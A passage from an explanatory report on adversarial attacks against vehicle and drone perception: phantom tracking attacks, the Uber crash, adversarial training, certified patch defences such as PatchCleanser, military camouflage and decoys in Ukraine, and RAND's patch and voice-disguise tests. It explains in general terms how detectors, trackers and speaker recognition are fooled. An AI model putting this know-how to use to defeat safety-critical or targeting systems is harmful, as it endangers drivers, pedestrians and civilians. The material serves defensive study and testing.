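A phantom also has to move plausibly. If it jumps 5 metres between frames a tenth of a second apart, its apparent speed is 180 kilometres per hour, and the tracker may treat it as a new object each time. Zhang, Luo and colleagues judge that an attack can mislead a tracker even if it works in fewer than 90 percent of frames, because the tracker fills in the missing frames. To mislead the prediction module directly, an attack must cause an error in every frame.

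An attacker can also start with a real object. Hallyburton and colleagues describe placing false points near a real car and then moving them gradually away, so that the tracker follows the points instead of the car. They report that sequences of frustum attacks misled Apollo's tracking and control in a simulator. Range-gate pull-off misleads a radar in a similar way, as gradual satellite spoofing does a position filter.

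### The Uber crash

A tracking failure can make accurate sensor data useless, as happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, and nobody was attacking them. Zhang and colleagues at RAND studied the crash using the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report.

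The software changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, each time discarding the record of where she had been. Even when it labelled her correctly, it therefore had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also treated any object labelled "other" as stationary.

That history matters because position measurements taken further apart in time give a more accurate speed. Suppose each position measurement has a typical error of 20 centimetres. Two measurements a tenth of a second apart give a speed with a typical error of about 2.8 metres per second, twice normal walking speed. Measurements a full second apart reduce the error to about 0.28 metres per second, small enough to tell a walking person from a stationary object. Six label changes in 5.6 seconds leave an average of less than a second of history between changes.

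Zhang and colleagues infer from the NTSB's timeline that the software relied on individual sensors' detections as they came in, without combining them. But they doubt that a majority vote would have saved the pedestrian, because by their account two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact. A case that is unusual for one neural network can be unusual for another, so sensors can fail together even without an attacker.

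They recommend that software keep a record of every object and match new detections to it regardless of their labels. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. According to the NTSB, this version would have prevented the collision.

In a system like Uber's original one, an attacker might have been able to stop the software from predicting the pedestrian's path by making its label for her change repeatedly, without having to hide her.

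## Defences that apply across sensors

Some defences work on the data that any sensor produces, or on the signal that any active sensor sends out. In principle, they apply to cameras, LiDARs, radars and radio receivers, but most of the evidence comes from camera images. A few are called "certified" because they come with a mathematical guarantee, though the guarantee covers less than the term suggests.

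### Training on attacked data

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each input that an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over |dᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + d, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, and the other symbols are the same as in the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, where J is the loss and d is the attacker's change, limited to ε per pixel. This is a min-max problem, because the attacker maximises the loss and the trainer minimises that maximum. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so the program approximates it. For each batch, it might alter the images in ten small steps that raise the loss, keeping every pixel within ε of its original value, and then adjust the weights once to lower the loss on the altered images. That takes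 about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

The invented pedestrian classifier shows why this reduces accuracy on clean images. Changing each of the 10,000 input pixels by 0.01 lowers a pedestrian's score by 5, so the classifier withstands the attack only on pictures that score above +5. Doubling all the weights would double both the scores and the effect of the attack, so it would not help. Training has to shift the weight towards clues that differ between the classes by much more than 0.01.

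Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Suppose a pedestrian's outline changes the brightness by 0.3 and lets the classifier label 90 percent of pictures correctly. Using a faint texture as well, which changes each pixel by only 0.005, raises accuracy to 98 percent. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 can reverse the texture, so adversarial training teaches the classifier to ignore it, and accuracy on ordinary pictures falls back to 90 percent. Zhu and colleagues saw this loss of accuracy when they trained a thermal detector to resist their insulated coat, and had to limit the share of attacked images.

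This training protects mainly against the kinds of change that the program searched. A classifier that withstands tiny changes that shift its score by 5 will still fail against the sticker, which covers 400 pixels and shifts the score by 10. Developers can add stickers, blur or false radar points to the training, but only if they have thought of those attacks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that many methods for making models more robust offer no guarantee and that adaptive attacks remain a significant challenge for them.

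Certified training aims to produce models whose robustness can be proved. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the share of images for which a verification program can prove that no change within ε alters the label, alongside accuracy under AutoAttack. If the proofs are valid, the first figure is a lower bound on accuracy against the worst possible attack. The second is an upper bound, because a stronger attack than AutoAttack may exist.

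### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) offered a proof of this kind for stickers, using a defence that works with any image classifier. If a mask hides the whole sticker, the classifier receives only genuine pixels and usually gets the label right. Because the sticker's location is unknown, the defence tries masks all over the picture.

The masks have to be wide enough to leave no gaps:

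m = p + s − 1

where m is the width of a mask, p is the width of the largest expected patch and s is the step from one mask to the next. For a picture 224 pixels wide and a patch of up to 32 pixels (2 percent of the area), a grid of six by six masks needs a step of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide. At least one of the 36 masks then hides the patch completely, wherever it is.

1. The classifier labels 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, the defence outputs that label.
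2. If they disagree, the defence takes each copy whose label differs from the most common one and adds a second mask to it, in each of the 36 positions. If all 36 results repeat the copy's label, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise it rejects the copy.
3. If it rejects all of these copies, it outputs the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a pedestrian "road". The defence makes 36 copies of the image, each with a mask in a different place. The classifier labels 34 copies "road", one "tree", and the one whose mask hides the patch "pedestrian". When the defence adds second masks to the "tree" copy, one of them hides the patch and the label changes to "pedestrian", so the defence rejects "tree". In the "pedestrian" copy, the first mask already hides the patch, so all 36 results are "pedestrian" and the defence outputs that correct label.

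To certify a picture, a tester takes the clean version, whose correct label is known, and tries every combination of two masks. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations, including those where both masks are in the same place. If the classifier is right every time, no patch up to the chosen size can make the defence output a wrong label:

- The 36 copies in the first round cannot all agree on a wrong label, because one of them has the patch hidden and keeps the correct label.
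- A copy with a wrong label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.
- The copy with the patch hidden always passes, because the tester has already checked every second mask on it.

The argument makes no assumption about the patch's design, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the defence completely.

### What the certificate covers

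The certificate applies to a digital image with a known correct label and one patch of up to a given size, at any position and with any content. Every pixel outside the patch has to match the clean image, so the certificate doesn't cover glare, infrared tint, rolling-shutter stripes or blur, all of which can change the whole frame. It applies to a classifier that gives the image one label, not to a detector that has to find several objects.

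The size limit matters on the road because a sticker fills more of the picture as the vehicle approaches. A sticker that covers 2 percent of the picture at 10 metres covers about 8 percent at 5 metres. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser certified 62.1 percent of images against a 2 percent patch. With larger masks, it certified 46.1 percent against an 8 percent patch and 20.5 percent against a 25 percent patch.

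An attacker could also cut the sticker in two. Xiang and colleagues extended the masks to handle this. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8 percent for two patches of 1 percent each, against 63.2 percent for a single patch of 2 percent. Allowing any rectangle of up to 1 percent, instead of only a square, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2 to 49.8 percent.

A car on the road has no correct label to check against. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking against the classifier's own output instead always fails when a patch has changed the label of a certifiable image. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which contradicts the classifier's output. PatchCleanser may still output the correct label, but the check cannot confirm that a guarantee applies. MRCert uses combinations of up to four masks to distinguish clean images from patched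 ones. It reached a certified accuracy of 35.1 percent on ImageNet images with a patch 16 pixels wide, assuming at most one patch per image.

Guaranteeing an alarm during an attack is easier than guaranteeing a correct label. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, a masking method called Minority Reports guaranteed an alarm for up to 74.3 percent of ImageNet images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a detection method that can certify almost every image the classifier labels correctly. But an attacker can set off the alarm at will, which may be enough to stop a car.

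### Recent certified accuracies

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, examined why PatchCleanser works poorly on traffic signs. A single mask near the border raised a small classifier's error rate to about 3 percent, while one over the central symbol raised it to between 50 and 59 percent. With this classifier, PatchCleanser could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit images they tested.

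They then trained the classifiers on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra masks over the centre. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already improved PatchCleanser on ordinary photographs by training on images with areas hidden. The table also includes the single-round method from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

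| Defence | Images | Largest patch | Correct without a patch | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCleanser, normal training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, training with masks | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

When Saxena and colleagues added real adversarial patches to the digital sign images, the classifier trained with masks was right 85.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy against the worst possible patch is therefore between 60.0 and 85.7 percent. The upper figure is probably too optimistic, because they designed the patches to fool the classifier without its defence. They used 2,000 images and trained each classifier once.

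CertMask's higher score is plausible because it hides less of the picture. It covers each copy with one mask 48 pixels wide, less than 5 percent of the area, while PatchCleanser's two masks can hide 16 percent. But the theorems by Lyu and colleagues concern where to put the masks, and the result also depends on the rule for voting on the copies' labels. In their test, six of the masks hide any given patch, and if the labels disagree, the defence outputs a label that appears exactly six times. An attacker who made a wrong label also appear six times could create a tie that the rule does not settle. The 75.5 percent figure is best read as a claim until someone proves that the voting rule works.

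These defences also take time. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needed an average of 0.67 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 9 metres. Using fewer masks reduced the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3 percent. CertMask is advertised as faster, but by its own formula the setting in the table requires more than a thousand masked copies of each image, while PatchCleanser requires at most 666.

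### Cleaning the input

Input purification is meant to remove the attacker's change before the data reaches the classifier. Defenders often use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. They add noise to the input to hide fine adversarial patterns, and the model then removes the noise step by step, filling in what ordinary images usually contain. More noise hides more of the attack but also more of the scene. Liu and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they cleaned radio signals.

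Purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, works less well against a printed patch than against a fine pattern, because noise strong enough to hide the patch's bold colours would also hide a pedestrian. DIFFender, a purification method designed for patches, therefore locates the patch first. It compares several denoised versions of the image, which tend to differ most where the patch is, and then repaints only that area.

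Repainting can introduce errors. If a sticker covers the first digit of a speed limit, the model can paint a realistic digit there but cannot recover the right one. Purification also lacks the kind of guarantee PatchCleanser gives, and an attacker can account for the cleaning step when designing the patch.

### Checking that the echo follows

In challenge-response sensing, an active sensor changes its emission unpredictably, for example by staying silent for a moment, and checks that the incoming signal changes to match. Pulse fingerprinting in LiDAR is an example.

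Suppose a radar divides time into slots of 20 microseconds and stays silent in 5 percent of them, chosen at random. An attacker who transmits continuously has a 0.95ⁿ chance of escaping detection over n slots. After 60 slots, or 1.2 milliseconds, this chance is less than 5 percent. The radar loses 5 percent of its measurements because it can't take any during the silent slots.

An attacker who listens before transmitting is harder to catch. If their equipment takes a microsecond to notice that the radar has gone silent, the radar has only that microsecond to detect the false signal. A device that only returns the radar's own signal, like mmSpoof, sends nothing during the silence, so the check misses it. Signals from other cars' radars during the silence can also cause false alarms, and the method cannot protect passive sensors such as cameras and satellite receivers. Zhang, Luo and colleagues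 write that raw-signal defences protect one type of sensor at a time and that stronger, adaptive spoofers can undermine them.

### Spare models and shuffled pixels

A challenge changes with every measurement, so learning an old one doesn't help the attacker. Other defences depend on a secret that stays the same for longer. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested two such defences on their small image classifier.

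One defence was to keep spare models, each trained on a third of the data, and switch to one if someone stole the model in use. Because each model had learned from less data, accuracy under the black-box attack fell from 18 percent to between 10 and 12 percent. A thief's white-box attack on the original model would reduce accuracy to 8 percent, so the defence lowers accuracy by six to eight percentage points against an ordinary attacker and raises it by two to four against a thief. Zhang and colleagues recommend spare models only where theft is very likely.

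The other was to shuffle the pixels of every image in a secret order before classifying it. This made the attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but cut accuracy by 20 percent. If that is a relative loss, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 73 to about 58 percent; if it means percentage points, it fell to 53. This type of network looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling separates those pixels. The protection also depends on keeping the order secret, because an attacker who learned it could include it in the gradient calculation. RAND left open what happens once an attacker finds out about the defence.

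Zhang and colleagues also suggest analysing aerial images at several scales, with a separate model for each, because a printed patch usually works only within a limited range of sizes. They did not test this defence. The nested patterns on the umbrellas that drew drones closer worked over a wide range of sizes, so an attacker might be able to design a patch for several scales at once.

### Attackers who know the defence

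A defence that stops existing attacks may simply be different from what those attacks were designed to beat, so it also has to face adaptive attacks. If the defence raises an alarm, an adaptive attacker can minimise

L = L_attack + λ · L_alarm

where L_attack falls as the attack gets closer to its goal, L_alarm rises with the risk of an alarm, and λ sets the balance between them. If the defence includes a step that blocks the gradient, such as rounding each pixel to a few brightness levels, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation or search by trial and error. If it adds random noise, they can average over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation.

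PercepGuard caught most of the basic umbrella attacks on tracking drones but hardly any of the adaptive ones, so testing it against only the basic attacks would have made it seem useful.

Several sensor defences from 2025 and 2026 have no published test against an adaptive attack. They include the thermal camera filters, the LiDAR chip that varies the strength of its pulses, the denoising network for radio signals and the ISD-SLAM positioning check. Sato and colleagues tested LiDAR pulse fingerprinting against an adaptive attack in 2025, and one of the sensors they tested lost all its points in the target area. In both cases where a defence failed, the test came from researchers developing an attack. PatchCleanser needs adaptive testing only for attacks its certificate doesn't cover.

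### Testing a defence under realistic conditions

A good test compares the system with and without the defence in three situations: no attack, a known attack and an adaptive attack. It also includes a harmless object the same size as the one used in the attack, such as a blank board or an ordinary umbrella, to separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of covering part of the target. The runs without an attack show how often the defence raises false alarms. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame means nearly two false alarms a minute.

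Whether an attack works can depend on range. Zhang and colleagues at RAND attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, using three detectors whose inner workings they fully knew. Digital versions of the patches had reduced detection to nearly zero. The printed patches interfered with the detectors at lower altitudes but stopped working above about 30 metres. A test for cars should start beyond the braking distance and continue until the car reaches the object.

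Tests should also present the object to the sensor from every angle that could occur in use. Zhu and colleagues did this with their thermal coat, while many earlier attacks with flat patterns covered only about 50 degrees to either side. Tests should include fog, heavy rain and snow too, because these weaken both a LiDAR and the attacks on it. A defence tuned in clear weather might flag rain as an attack, or miss a real attack whose signal is weaker than the defence was tuned to detect.

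An attack's success in single frames is weak evidence that it would work over a whole approach. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which an error in a car's prediction of another vehicle's path was much harder to sustain for six frames than to cause in one. Testers should therefore report how long each error lasted and how far from the car it occurred, as well as the share of frames affected.

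The most important thing to measure in a test is what the vehicle does. Apollo, for example, smooths the paths of other vehicles before predicting where they will go, and may skip the prediction if an object is moving too slowly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that a published attack that makes a parked car seem about to move would fail against Apollo, because it would not predict a path for a stationary object. Testers who connect their own detector, tracker and predictor would miss this. They should run the complete driving software, with all its sensors, and record whether the car brakes in time, brakes without reason or leaves its lane.

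The number of runs limits what a test can prove. If a defence succeeds in all of 30 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure for each combination of distance, angle and weather that the claim covers.

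## What armies do and what has been shown in the field

Armies in Ukraine use paint, dummies and false radio signals against enemy drones, some of which now carry target-recognition software. Reports from the war describe these methods in detail but seldom measure their effect on the software. In tests published in 2022, RAND measured how printed patterns and altered recordings affect recognition software, and found optimised attacks much harder to use than laboratory results suggest.

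### Why drones recognise targets themselves

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to its operator and often satellite positioning, and both sides in Ukraine jam these signals. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes onboard recognition as a response to this jamming. The operator flies the drone to the right area and may pick a target in the camera image. If the link then fails, software on the drone compares each new image with stored examples, finds the target again and steers towards it. If a drone flies at 100 kilometres per hour and loses its link a kilometre from the target, the software has to steer for 36 seconds.

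It is harder to establish how much these drones do alone. Ukraine has used the American-made Hornet since spring 2026 against lorries up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 report by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, the operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then attacks without further help. Some experts believe it can also choose targets itself. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, replied that a person always authorises the strike. The head of Fire Point, a Ukrainian arms maker, similarly told UNN that her company's drones compare camera images with a map to correct their final approach, but that a person still has to be involved. Brave1 and Fire Point are interested parties, and outsiders can't easily check their statements.

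The division of work matters because a disguise can interfere before or after the operator chooses a target. If the software doesn't flag a lorry, an operator watching several drones may never look at it. Once the operator has chosen the lorry, a disguise has to make the drone lose an object it is already following. Bold paint may not help with that, and could even make the lorry easier to follow.

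### Painted lorries and tyres on wings

In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military lorries covered in black and white stripes. The design resembles dazzle camouflage, which navies used in the First World War to make submarine crews misjudge a ship's course and speed. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that the paint makes the lorries look unlike the pictures that detection software learned from. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy agreed that unfamiliar patterns would affect a detector. Humphreys expects the benefit to be brief, because engineers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern, and a swirling design had already appeared.

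UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) reports that Ukrainian analysts see almost no sense in using the paint against machine vision, because dazzle worked on large ships viewed from long distances through optical rangefinders. That is a good reason to doubt the comparison with ships, but it doesn't rebut Humphreys's argument, which applies to any unfamiliar appearance.

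The paint's disadvantages are clearer. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) points out that the paint makes a lorry easier for a human pilot to see and doesn't hide it from a thermal camera. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, adds that people still choose the targets, which casts doubt on the whole approach.

None of these experts had measurements. Lrytas cites a monitoring group that counted 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but a count of strikes can't show whether paint works unless someone also records how many painted and plain lorries drove the same roads. Even good records may be inconclusive. According to Fast Company, the British Admiralty found in 1918 that submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47 percent of sailings and unpainted ships on 1.12 percent. But only 43 percent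 of the painted ships hit by torpedoes sank, compared with 54 percent of the unpainted ones.

The evidence for a simpler disguise is slightly better. In 2023, images showed Russian military aircraft with car tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it difficult for many computer vision models to identify a plane. She was in a better position to know than an outside expert, but she gave no figures. Tyres and stripes require no access to the enemy's model, unlike the optimised patches that researchers print.

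### Decoys and false signals

A decoy can deceive people, radars and software at once, so its success in battle seldom shows which of them it fooled. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, an October article for the online magazine War on the Rocks, Maurin (2026) describes a deception from his service in Ukraine that fooled people and involved no classifier. In January 2025, his unit did not know who held a trench near Pokrovsk. He made a radio call that he knew the Russians would intercept, pretending to be in the trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, which revealed that the Russians held it.

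Decoys also make an enemy waste munitions. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones alongside armed ones. These decoys are made of foam or wood and carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves and reflects them back towards the radar. The lens gives a small decoy a radar echo like that of an armed drone. Maurin cites media reports that such decoys made up half of the swarms.

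Decoys cost less than 10,000 US dollars each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million. If a defender fires one 500,000-dollar missile at each of 50 decoys in a swarm, it spends 25 million dollars to destroy decoys worth at most half a million. Using one of Ukraine's 2,500-dollar Sting interceptor drones against each decoy instead would cost 125,000 dollars, possibly less than the decoys.

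On the ground, the costs favour the attacker. High-end inflatable vehicles cost between 10,000 and 100,000 dollars, but a Ukrainian commander puts a mass-produced attack drone at 400 dollars before the explosive and any special sensor. A 10,000-dollar decoy would therefore have to absorb 25 drones to cost the enemy as much as it cost its owner. It may still be worth buying if it protects something valuable:

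p · V > D

where D is the decoy's price, V is the value of the real equipment and p is the probability that the decoy draws a strike that would otherwise have destroyed that equipment. If the decoy stands near a gun worth 500,000 dollars, it pays for itself if p is above 2 percent.

Maurin argues that armies should now aim such deception at the enemy's automated chain of sensors and classifiers as well as at its commanders. But he calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He thinks a new decoy might work briefly, until the enemy has confirmed examples to train on. He treats this as a hypothesis too, because outsiders can't observe what military classifiers decide. His caution is credible partly because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial reason to claim more.

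The effect of deception is no easier to judge in larger operations. In September 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove in Operation Vivaldi, and its commander called deception a key factor. A special unit created false signatures to mislead the Russians. But the corps also struck Russian drone pilots and, according to its deputy commander, used jammers and other electronic warfare equipment to help suppress about 20,000 drones. Nobody can tell from the result how much the deception contributed, or whether it affected any software.

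Russian forces have kept adding dummies. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, from November 2026, describes uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns along supply roads, probably meant to distract drones with machine vision. UNN says there is no reliable data on whether this works. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from December 2026, describes dummy launchers placed in plain view near real ones that are much better hidden. This trick would also work on a human operator.

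### Exercises and plans in the US Army

The US Army has tested similar methods in exercises. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* reports that in early 2025, a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division placed radio transmitters next to inflatable guns at a training centre in Germany. The opposing force detected the signals, sent a drone or a scout to confirm that artillery was there, and fired at the decoys three times. The brigade's radars tracked the incoming rounds, and it returned simulated fire. This is good evidence that signals and dummies can support each other, although they again deceived people rather than AI systems. Later that year, according to AFCEA's *Army Authorities Expect New Tools To Help Advance TiC 2.0*, the 101st Airborne Division introduced a decoy transmitter that makes soldiers appear to be somewhere else.

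Plans for 2026 would give more of this work to drones and ground robots. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, describes deception as an emerging primary task for uncrewed vehicles. The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors* summarises an October talk by Colonel Timothy Price, who commands a regiment based in Germany. To get through a minefield, his troops might fly cheap drones towards the enemy to make it switch on its radars and jammers, revealing their positions. Ground robots with decoy transmitters would then imitate preparations for a breach in one place while the real breach happened elsewhere.

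Price was describing a concept, not a programme or product. The funding and organisation behind such ideas are also still being settled. Military Times' *Recap* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to increase its stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions and is requesting about 50 billion dollars to do so. Soldiers at Fort Bragg have tested small drones in support of troops breaching obstacles, which is closer to Price's scenario, but the test did not involve deception.

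### RAND's patched Jeep

Zhang and colleagues at RAND studied whether an enemy could hide something valuable from American surveillance. In their near-future scenario, the United States searches for the object with cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted radio signals. People can examine only a small share of the data, so software searches all of it, combines the detections and passes the positive ones to an analyst. The enemy cannot get into the computers, so it has to change what the sensors record.

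The flights over a patched Jeep, mentioned earlier, tested the camera part of this scenario. The team drove the Jeep, with and without patches, around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They also laid patches on the ground along its route. All three detectors used the Faster R-CNN design, but the team had trained them on different sets of aerial images.

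Without patches, the detectors drew a box around the Jeep in most frames, although one often labelled it a building. With patches, they failed to draw the box correctly at low altitude. In one example from 100 feet, they detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could not record the pattern clearly and the patches stopped working. At 400 feet, a patch covers a sixteenth as many pixels as at 100 feet.

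Zhang and colleagues conclude that an enemy would need patches at least as large as football fields to work at real surveillance distances, which would suit only targets that rarely move. With the same lens, a 1-metre patch that works from 100 feet would have to be 250 metres wide to work from 25,000 feet, but a longer lens would reduce the size needed. The team gives no success rate for the printed patches, and two of the three detectors had not been trained for desert scenes. The flights therefore show that the effect depends strongly on height, but not how often an enemy could expect it to work.

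### One detection every 3.3 seconds

In RAND's example, a patch hides a vehicle in 99 percent of frames in a video running at 30 frames a second. The system would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which Zhang and colleagues consider enough for a "clever processing algorithm" to follow it.

Whether software can track the vehicle from these detections depends on the algorithm. At 50 kilometres per hour, the vehicle moves about 46 metres between detections. On an empty desert track, software could easily connect them, but on a busy road it might connect them to other vehicles. A tracker that needs three detections in a row would do far worse. If frames are independent, the patch would take about nine hours on average to fail three times in a row.

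The calculation also assumes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, that errors in different frames are unrelated. In practice, they tend to come in runs. A failure rate of 1 percent over an hour could mean a detection every few seconds, or 36 seconds of continuous detection and none for the rest of the hour. RAND's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat 99 percent as near-perfect concealment, but it does not prove that the vehicle would be found.

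### Disguising a voice

RAND tested whether an enemy could stop software from recognising the speaker in an intercepted radio signal while a human listener still understood the message. Using Mandarin recordings of 100 people and a freely available speaker-identification network, RAND compared simple changes to the recordings with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds noise too faint to notice and optimised to mislead a network.

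| Change to the recording | Speaker identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

RAND found that lowering a recording's sampling rate by 10 percent significantly reduced accuracy, although people couldn't hear the difference. The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recording measures the sound, and lowering it discards the highest frequencies. A recording with 16,000 samples a second can hold frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, and a 10 percent cut lowers that limit to 7,200.

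The comparison is somewhat unfair to the optimised attack, which its inventors designed to fool speech-to-text software. It was very effective at that task. The team altered a recording of the phrase "we plan on retreating" so that the software transcribed it as "continue forward", though a listener would not notice any difference. An attack optimised against the speaker-identification network itself might have done better than 70 percent.

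The optimised static failed over a real radio link because background and recording noise disrupted it. When the team sent clips through a small software-controlled radio, even the unaltered ones arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe. FAKEBOB, a later attack that RAND did not test, needs only the network's outputs from repeated queries. It reportedly works over the air 70 to 100 percent of the time, though typically in a quiet room with the speaker next to the microphone. Zhang and colleagues therefore thought attacks on voice recognition might be getting close to practical use.

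The simple changes leave statistical traces, which software with a large collection of normal recordings could use to detect tampering. The optimised attack was much harder to detect this way. An army could also train its software on many sampling rates, or reduce every recording to the lowest rate before identifying the speaker.

### How well RAND's conclusion has held up

RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers suggest, because they require a lot of knowledge and cheaper methods often work better. Some later evidence supports this. The printed patterns that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars in 2024 mostly failed, although laboratory results had suggested they would work much better. In Ukraine, the visible countermeasures are stripes, tyres and dummies, not patterns computed for a particular network. Zhang and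 colleagues also report that they couldn't reproduce some published attacks, and suspect that the original researchers had selected their best examples.

The conclusion is weaker for drones that attack at close range. RAND's patches failed because the camera was too far away, but a strike drone flies towards its target and gets within 30 metres. The printed umbrella that Xie and colleagues tested did draw in commercial drones, though partly by working as an ordinary decoy. A strike drone at 100 kilometres per hour would also cover the last 30 metres in about a second, leaving a patch little time to change the drone's course.

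RAND's study examined only hiding, so its conclusion does not apply to decoys. It left deception for future work, partly because time and money were limited and partly because its sponsor preferred that. Yet much of what armies now do, from setting up mannequins to sending false radio signals, is meant to make the enemy detect something that isn't there.

Recognition software has also changed since 2022, and it isn't clear whether it has become easier or harder to fool. In the thermal coat experiments, a transformer-based detector was harder to fool than YOLO models. But the umbrella that worked on commercial drones carried a pattern made to fool a transformer-based tracker. RAND's result is therefore most convincing for the case it tested, a vehicle hiding from a camera high above it. An army would have to repeat the flights with its current models before relying on that result.

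### Wrong targets and too many alarms

An error in a weapon's recognition software can waste a munition or kill someone. Civilian and military vehicles share the roads that Ukraine's drones attack, and De Cubber warns that software trained on military buses must not label school buses as military. An expert quoted by UNN says a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could suffer a system error and endanger civilians or its own side's troops. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an essay for NATO's air power centre, says an autonomous weapon could mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones. None of these warnings describes a known incident.

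Camouflage can make such errors more likely even when it fails to protect the vehicle. Suppose 20 military and 1,000 civilian lorries use a road each day, and a detector flags 19 of the military ones and 2 percent of the civilian ones. The operator has 39 images to check, and about half show military lorries. Striped paint cuts the military detections to 10. If engineers make the detector more sensitive so that it detects 19 again, it might also flag 10 percent of the civilian lorries. The operator would then have 119 images to check, and about five out of six would show civilian lorries.

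Decoys could add to this overload until, as RAND warns, analysts have to ignore the software altogether. But engineers can retrain the software on decoys that analysts identify, whereas they get no examples from objects that were hidden successfully, because those trigger no alarm.

Alhajjar recommends keeping people involved because they can recognise an attack and correct the system. That should work against zebra stripes, which are obvious to a person, but it is less reliable against a good decoy. In the 2025 exercise in Germany, the opposing force used a drone or a scout to check the inflatable guns before firing, and still fired at them three times.

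### Research programmes and testing rules

RAND advised the US Department of Defense to reproduce published attacks, in simulation or physically, to find out which ones matter in practice. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already begun GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme that funded theory, defences and shared testing tools. The tools include Armory, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real surroundings. A later DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a red team that attacks the military's own AI-equipped systems to find their weaknesses. This is closer to RAND's advice because a red team can test a complete system in the field instead of a detector on stored images.

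Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, also requires tests to show that an autonomous weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve every strike.

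The principles for military AI that NATO members adopted in 2021 are more general. They call for testing safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life, but leave the procedures to existing NATO and national certification. They set no minimum level of resistance to decoys or camouflage.

Testing takes time, and the enemy can repaint a lorry in a day. Even if updating a weapon's software takes only hours, the US directive requires further tests after the change. An army that retrained its drones for every new paint pattern would have to repeat at least some of the hundreds of test runs needed to show a low failure rate, or send out software it had not fully tested.
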